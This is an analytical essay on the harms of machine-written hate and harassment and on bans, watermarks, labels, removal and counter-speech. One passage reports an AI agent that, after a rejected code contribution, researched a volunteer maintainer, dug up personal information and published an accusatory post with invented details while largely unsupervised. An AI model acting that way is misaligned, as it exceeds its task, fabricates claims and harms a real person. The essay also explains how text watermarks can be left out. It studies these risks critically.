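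A field experiment on X gives a better idea of how hostile posts affect readers in a real feed. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that identified posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms. Over ten days, it moved these posts up in some participants' feeds and down in others'. According to Northeastern University, people who saw more of these posts felt about two points cooler towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer felt about two points warmer.

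This design provides strong evidence of causation because the researchers randomly chose whose feeds to change and the rest of the platform stayed the same. It also partly answers a question left open by the experiments that hid toxic posts, since increasing hostility had about the opposite effect of reducing it. But the researchers only moved posts already in the feed. A tenfold increase in hostile posts might have a much larger effect, or people might stop noticing them. Feelings about a rival party may also be easier or harder to change than feelings about an ethnic or religious group.

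A two-point change is small for one person but could matter if it affected millions. It would take several such changes to turn mild dislike into hatred, and a ten-day experiment is too short to show whether they accumulate.

### Distress and withdrawal in targets

Madriaza and colleagues cite surveys in which 11% of adults in New Zealand and 41% in the United States said they had been targets of online abuse. Differences in the questions probably explain some of that gap. Neither figure separates abuse by one stranger from abuse by an organised campaign, or human-written messages from machine-written ones.

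Ping and colleagues cite interviews in which people, particularly women, said hate speech affected them much as a traumatic event would, with effects including fear, stress and depression. Interviews can show how abuse feels and what it leads people to do, but not how common these reactions are.

Research on cyberbullying has larger samples. Madriaza and colleagues cite a review which found that young victims were 2.35 times as likely as others to harm themselves and 2.57 times as likely to attempt suicide. Bullies may pick on children who are already unhappy, so these figures don't prove that bullying caused the harm. The association is strong enough to take seriously, but it includes bullying by people who know their victims as well as by strangers.

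The largest effect in the table, on depressive symptoms, comes from only two experiments. The same review found no clear effect of hate speech on negative emotions about what people had read, which is hard to reconcile with a large effect on depression. The review mostly covers people who read hate about a group, not people who receive abuse addressed to them by name.

Machine-written abuse could be more frightening than the same messages from one known person, because it can appear to come from a crowd. Suppose a woman thinks there is a chance q that any one of her abusers would really attack her. If n abusers act independently, the chance that at least one would do so is

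1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a single abuser poses a 0.1% risk to the target, 200 apparent abusers suggest a risk of about 18%. If one person runs all 200 accounts, the real risk may be close to 0.1%, but the target's fear is based on the higher figure. Learning that a machine wrote the messages might therefore reassure her, or it might alarm her because someone went to the trouble of setting it up. No experiment has tested which reaction is more common.

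A case from February 2026 shows that an AI agent can research and attack a particular person. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the program, rejected the change under a rule that a person must take part in any new contribution. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. In an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database (*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, 2026), Shambaugh says the agent had gone through his past work, searched the web for personal information and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology.

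The post was toxic text but not hate speech, since it attacked Shambaugh for what he had done. He wrote that he could handle it and called the attack "ineffectual", but he thought it would have worked on someone else, such as a person with a secret. He also worried that an employer's AI might find the post years later and believe it. In a later instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, he reported that the episode had led to more false text when a journalist used AI to fabricate quotes.

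At first it was unclear whether the agent had acted on its own. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody could know this without seeing the agent's prompt. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described a setup with very little supervision, according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had an obvious reason to deny ordering the attack, but the account fits how people use such agents, often leaving them running for days.

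If the operator's account is true, a personal attack doesn't require a person who wants to carry it out, which weakens one reason to doubt that such attacks will become common. An agent with a goal and web access may attack whoever stands in its way, even if its owner has never heard of that person. One incident isn't enough to tell how often this happens. Shambaugh was also better placed than most targets to defend himself, because he could answer publicly in front of a large technical community.

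### Violence

Experiments on attitudes can't measure violence, partly because it is so rare. If hateful posts led one reader in 100,000 to attack someone, ten million readers would mean 100 attacks, but the largest experiment that Madriaza and colleagues reviewed, with 1,112 participants, would almost certainly include no attackers. Their finding that exposure to hate does not increase support for political violence is therefore only mildly reassuring. The correlation between exposure and violent behaviour shown in the table is not much more informative, because violent people may look for hateful material.

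Economists have tried to get around this by studying whole towns. Müller and Schwarz (2020), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted attacks on refugees more strongly in German towns with heavier social media use than in otherwise similar towns.

As a simplified example, suppose that anti-refugee posts increase across the country one month, and attacks rise by three in a group of towns with many Facebook users and by one in a similar group with few. National news could have angered people everywhere, but that would explain only one extra attack in each group. The other two in the first group seem to be related to Facebook.

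People in towns with many Facebook users might still react more strongly to the news for some other reason. Müller and Schwarz therefore also studied major Facebook and internet outages, whose timing was unrelated to local feelings about refugees. If Facebook helps cause attacks, the link between Facebook use and attacks should weaken during an outage. Müller and Schwarz conclude that social media can help spread violent crime by spreading extreme views.

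The outages are much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be. But an outage cuts off everything on Facebook, including ordinary news and any messages in which people plan attacks, so it can't isolate the effect of reading hateful posts. Data on towns also don't show whether the attackers had read such posts.

A later study, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022), supports the finding with a different event. It found that Germany's NetzDG, a law on removing illegal content from social media, reduced attacks on refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users. The two studies share two researchers, so they are not fully independent, and both cover only one country and one group of victims. Madriaza and colleagues found no direct effect of online hate on hate crimes overall, so the link may depend on local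 conditions, such as a recent arrival of refugees or an active far-right network.

People wrote the posts in these studies, but a reader who responds to a rumour about refugees with violence probably doesn't check whether a person wrote it. Machine-written posts could lead to more such attacks if they reached people who would not otherwise have read the same message.

On balance, the evidence suggests that reach is a poor measure of harm, at least for harassment. The effects on ordinary readers are mostly small or uncertain, while targets report serious distress that does not depend on an audience. Machine-written text also seems to persuade readers about as well as human writing does, which supports one assumption behind the argument from cheap writing. The argument from attention still matters for violence, because the German findings depend on posts reaching people who might act on them.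 The main weakness in the case about harassment is that nobody has measured how much distress machine-written abuse adds to the distress human abusers already cause.

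## What account bans, watermarks, labels, removal and counter-speech achieve

Besides using safety training and detectors, AI companies can counter machine-written hate by banning abusive users and putting a hidden mark in the text their models write. Platforms can label or remove posts, and anyone can reply to them. The evidence on these measures is patchy. AI companies publish a lot about the accounts they ban but little about what those users did next, and the main experiments on labels used civil messages.

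### Account bans

OpenAI and Anthropic find accounts to ban by looking for single bad requests and for patterns in each account's behavior. They also search social media for text that matches their models' answers, to find where it was posted.

Anthropic's account bans rose from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 to 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to the 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its *System Trust and Reporting*, respectively. Anthropic does not break these totals down by reason, so they don't show how many banned users wanted hate speech. A user can also lose an account for using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, for example. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals but less than 0.4% of the bans. Most banned users did not appeal,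 perhaps because many of the accounts were disposable.

The companies' case reports are more informative. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence cases from between December 2025 and August 2026.

Most of these networks spread propaganda, but some also attacked minorities or particular people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one group of banned users who had asked ChatGPT for large batches of short comments in Chinese, including ones that repeated anti-Jewish tropes or harassed dissidents. Another group asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, but the model refused to write personal attacks on him. One of the Iranian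 operations that Anthropic banned produced material against the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority.

Banned users often come back. OpenAI banned a Russian operation called Stop News in October 2024 and reported banning it again a year later. By then its operators were also using other companies' tools to make videos. According to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025), an operation probably linked to Iran returned after an August 2024 ban and took more care to keep its projects separate.

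Other banned users move to a competitor. Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to write posts and to decide when its bots should comment, like or share. OpenAI later linked the operation to an actor whose accounts it had already banned in 2024. In another case, OpenAI told Anthropic about a user in Kenya who had returned after a ban, and Anthropic then found a political campaign that was using Claude to write tweets in batches of 50.

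These cases show that bans can fail, but not how often. Companies can report only the returning users they recognise. They cannot tell whether someone has given up after a ban or switched to an open-weight model on a private computer, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many banned users do either.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains the closest thing to direct evidence of switching models. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's reports described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that ran Chinese open-weight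 models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines.

This was a test of a refusal, since the ban came later, but a ban would have left the operators with the same alternatives. The campaign failed for other reasons. The user said that platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. The campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had no more than four views each, and its most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.

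Bans add little to the cost of a campaign unless they come very quickly. If a new account costs c and writes m posts before the company closes it, bans add c/m to the cost of each post. Anthropic describes one man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines, 300 invented news stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 114 items per account. If each account had cost him $5 to set up, an illustrative guess, the accounts would have added about four cents per item. The company would have to close each $5 account after about a dozen posts to make a machine-written post as expensive as Musser's 44-cent handwritten one.

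A ban also leaves the operator's audience in place. In another of the cases from February 2026, a user linked to the Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most successful got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views from an account with 827. Without ChatGPT, the larger account would still have its followers, and its owner could post text from another model or write the posts by hand. One Chinese network on X kept posting after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts.

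Some banned operations had used language models for only a small part of their material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute whose operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising its website. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere, so they did not need a model to fill the site.

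The best argument for monitoring and banning users is that it exposes them. The Chinese user revealed the campaign by asking ChatGPT to edit the campaign's progress reports, and investigators traced the invented institute from its advertising posts. Both companies pass what they find to platforms, which can then remove the accounts that post the text. But AI companies can't see what operators do with models they run themselves.

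### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers don't notice but a program can detect. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes one of the best-known methods. Before the model picks each word, a random number generator splits its vocabulary into a favoured list and a disfavoured list. The split depends on the text so far, so it changes from word to word. The method then slightly raises the model's scores for the favoured words. The model still picks a disfavoured word when it is clearly the right one, but when several words would do, it picks a favoured one more often.

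Anyone who knows the rule for making the lists can recreate them and count the favoured words. (Models actually choose tokens, but whole words make the arithmetic easier to follow.) If γ is the share of the vocabulary on the favoured list, a person who knows nothing about the lists will use favoured words about a share γ of the time. For a text of T words, of which g are favoured, the test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

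The fraction divides the number of favoured words beyond what chance would produce by the typical size of chance variation. The result, z, measures how surprising the count would be if a person had written the text. With a threshold of 4, the test wrongly flags about three human texts in 100,000.

Suppose a watermark favours half the vocabulary and the model uses favoured words 70% of the time. A 50-word post then contains 35 favoured words, compared with 25 expected by chance, so z is 10/√12.5, or about 2.8, which is too low to flag. A 200-word text contains 140, compared with 100 expected by chance, so z is 40/√50, or about 5.7, well above the threshold. At this strength, the test can flag only texts longer than 100 words, and most insults are far shorter.

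A platform could lower the threshold to 2.8, but the test would then wrongly flag about 2,600 of every million human posts instead of about 30. The developer could also make the watermark stronger. If the model never used a disfavoured word, 16 tokens would be enough to reach the threshold. But the writing would suffer, because the model would have to avoid disfavoured words even where no other word made sense.

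Some text is hard to watermark at any length. When the next word is almost certain, as in a familiar phrase, a small bonus for favoured words doesn't change the model's choice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* explains that detection therefore depends on how much freedom the model has in choosing its words. The repetitive vocabulary of insults that Pletenev and colleagues found probably leaves less freedom than a newspaper article does.

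Platforms could partly solve the problem of length by testing several posts together. Four 50-word posts from one account, with the same share of favoured words, give the same z of 5.7 as a single 200-word text. Pooling messages by recipient could also help against harassment. If 200 accounts each send a woman a ten-word message, each message is too short to test, but the 2,000 words together would give a z of about 18. The platform could then see that a machine had written most of the messages, even if each one looked harmless to a detector. The AI company would have to share its test with the platform, and the platform would have to read messages that many people would prefer to keep private.

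A Google trial provides good evidence that a large product can watermark its text without noticeably harming quality. In 2024, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally in a trial with about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot. Google's method chooses words differently from the favoured-list scheme but also leaves a pattern that a program can find. The trial did not test whether platforms could use the marks to find abuse.

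The European Union's AI Act now requires companies to mark machine-written text in a way that software can read. According to ComplianceHub, a website on regulation, the rule has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, while systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL puts the maximum fine for breaking the Act's transparency rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

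The rules can't bind someone who runs an open-weight model in private. The program that runs the model adds the favoured-list watermark as the model generates text, so a user who controls that program can leave the watermark out. Watermarks will therefore mostly flag text from people who use commercial models, nearly all of them for innocent reasons. A watermark also shows only that a machine wrote the text, so a refugee's machine-translated request for help would carry the same mark as a machine-written attack on refugees.

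### Labels

Labels are meant to show readers that a machine wrote a message, which software can detect from a hidden watermark. Readers who know this might trust the message less or think more carefully before sharing it.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels change how people respond to messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a person had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it, even though 94.6% of the participants who saw a label believed it.

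Other experiments have found that labels affect how people judge a message or its source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, cites one in which people judged arguments to be significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. The difference was largest when the alternative label named a human expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages with an AI label, though the messages themselves were highly effective. In a third, people thought an AI adviser less competent but were just as willing to use or share its advice.

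These results conflict less than they seem to, because labels appear to lower people's opinion of the author more reliably than they change what people believe or do. Someone can think poorly of a machine as a source and still accept its argument. A campaign to turn readers against a minority depends on changing their beliefs, so labels would probably do little to weaken politely worded hostility like that in SoftHateBench.

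A label might help the target of abuse more than it helps other readers, if she could learn from it that one person's software was running what looked like a crowd of people. But the platform would have to recognise the accounts as automated, because whoever runs the campaign won't label them.

European law now requires visible labels in some cases, but few of them involve abuse. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the AI Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026. Amendments that postponed other parts of the Act left these duties in place. They cover deepfakes and some machine-written text. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026) describes the text duty as covering matters of public interest where nobody has reviewed the text or taken editorial control of it. In June, the European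 Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that gives companies practical steps for complying.

This rule covers automated news sites much better than hate campaigns. An article on migration that a website publishes automatically would need a label, but a threat in a private message would not, because it does not inform the public. A party that uses a tool like Alternita could also argue that it is exempt because its staff check each post before it goes out.

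### Removal

Removing a post prevents only the views it would have received afterwards, so speed matters. A simple model shows how much. Suppose a post's audience fades steadily, so that it gets half of its views in the first L hours, half of the rest in the next L hours, and so on. Removing it after t hours then prevents this share of its views:

share prevented = 2^(−t/L)

The table applies the formula to two invented posts, one that people soon stop seeing, like a reply in a busy thread, and one that they keep finding for days, like a recommended video.

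| Removed after | Half of the views come in 2 hours | Half of the views come in 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% prevented | 99% prevented |
| 1 day | 0.02% prevented | 87% prevented |
| 7 days | almost none prevented | 38% prevented |

A one-day deadline would therefore be strict enough for the video but nearly useless for the reply. Real posts fade less smoothly, and a well-known account can revive an old one by sharing it. Early removal also stops people from copying or sharing the post, a benefit the formula leaves out. That matters for material like the song about strikes on Tel Aviv, which spread mainly through other users' copies.

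Platforms can remove a high share of posts but do so only after people have seen them, as CyberWell's figures showed. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about illegal content in general.

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates removal without setting a fixed deadline. Platforms must give people an easy way to report illegal content, decide on reports promptly, and explain their decisions to the users whose posts they restrict. They must prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have approved for their expertise. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. But the Act gives trusted flaggers no money, a problem reflected in the title of one study of them, *There is literally zero funding* (2026). A group that checks posts by hand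 on a small budget can't keep up with a campaign that posts thousands of times a day.

Germany's earlier law, the NetzDG, was stricter and generally gave large platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts. Jiménez Durán and colleagues measured its effect on attacks against refugees, and their result is the best evidence that removal can reduce harm offline. Speed may not explain the effect, since the law also made platforms handle complaints more systematically. Both laws apply only to illegal content, which leaves out much of what the UN would call hate speech and nearly all soft hate.

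Pressure for quick removal can also help harassers, because a platform that removes whatever people report will sometimes silence the victim. The Chinese operation that OpenAI described in February 2026 reported dissidents' accounts for invented violations, sometimes with fake evidence. A language model can write such complaints as easily as it writes insults. If a platform investigates every report carefully, however, it will often act only after most of a post's audience has seen it.

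Removing accounts avoids part of this problem, because a new account starts without followers. Platforms removed almost 200 accounts from the campaign against Takaichi, which may have helped keep its audience small, though the campaign was attracting little interest anyway. X also suspended a group of accounts linked to one of the networks in OpenAI's June 2026 report. All of them were less than a year old and had few or no followers. Fast removal works best against networks like these. It is harder to use against a politician with a million followers, because platforms are reluctant to ban one.

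Removal helps the target of an attack only if it happens before she reads the message (t = 0 in the formula). A platform can achieve this by holding messages from new accounts or strangers until a filter or the recipient approves them, but this also makes it harder for honest strangers to get in touch.

### Counter-speech

Counter-speech is a reply that challenges a hateful post, for example by correcting a false claim or asking the author to consider the people it describes. It leaves the post up, so it avoids the censorship disputes that removal causes. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (2024) argues that counter-speech can work better than removing posts or users, but says that researchers do not yet understand well which kinds work best, or when.

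Language models have made counter-speech as easy to write as hate speech. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) describe what they call the first real-life test of machine-written counter-speech. Their system automatically posted 753 machine-written replies to Polish tweets containing hate speech about Ukrainian refugees. Other users engaged significantly less with these tweets than with similar ones that got no reply. Among tweets with at least ten views, engagement was more than 20% lower.

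This is encouraging because the replies went to real posts on a real platform, and the researchers measured what people did instead of asking for their opinions. But a threshold of ten views suggests that many of the tweets had tiny audiences. A single reply is much easier to miss under a tweet with 50,000 views and hundreds of comments than under one with 50 views. Lower engagement also doesn't show that anyone thought better of refugees, or that the people who wrote the tweets posted less hate afterwards.

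Researchers have since tried to improve the replies by giving the model more information. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) compared generic replies with ones that took account of the author's profile, the conversation or the norms of the community, and found that the tailored replies could be more persuasive. However, it measured people's ratings of the replies, and the research on labels shows that such ratings are a poor guide to a message's effects. A reply that uses details from someone's profile could also feel like surveillance and provoke more abuse.

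Automatic counter-speech has the same problem with false alarms as automatic removal. A system that replied to everything it flagged, with the precision Gemini 3.5 had on Bluesky, would rebuke nearly as many innocent people as guilty ones. Having a person approve each reply would prevent most of these mistakes, but each reply would then cost far more to produce than the hateful post it answers.

Counter-speech can't persuade a poster that is a bot, but it can still influence other readers. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that labelling AI-written replies as such might not make them less convincing to those readers. However, replies could push the original post into more feeds on platforms that treat comments as a sign of interest. If both the hate and the replies come from machines, people may also stop reading the thread. That would limit the harm from the hate, but the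 discussion would be lost too.

### Which part of the chain each measure changes

The table shows which factor in the harm formula each measure mainly changes: the number of texts (N), the share that stay up (p), the views per post (v) or the harm per view (h). It also shows whether the measure still works when the operator runs an open-weight model privately.

| Measure | Main factor | Works against private open-weight models? |
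|---|---|---|
| Account bans by AI companies | N | No |
| Watermarks | p, if platforms act on them | No, if the operator leaves them out |
| Labels | h | Only if the platform can identify the text some other way |
| Removal of posts | p when it is fast; when it is slow, most views have already happened | Yes |
| Removal of accounts | p, and v for later posts, because followers are lost | Yes |
| Counter-speech | v, and possibly h | Yes |

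Because the formula multiplies the factors, halving any of them halves the total. But an operator can restore N within hours by switching models, while followers take months to replace, so platforms have more durable ways to limit a campaign than AI companies do. This supports the advice of people concerned with harassment, who want changes to platforms and products more than restrictions on models. It also fits the argument from attention, since the campaigns that AI companies banned had already mostly failed to find readers. The formula is a poor guide to private threats, though. A filter that acts before delivery is the measure most likely to help with those, but none of these evaluations tested one.
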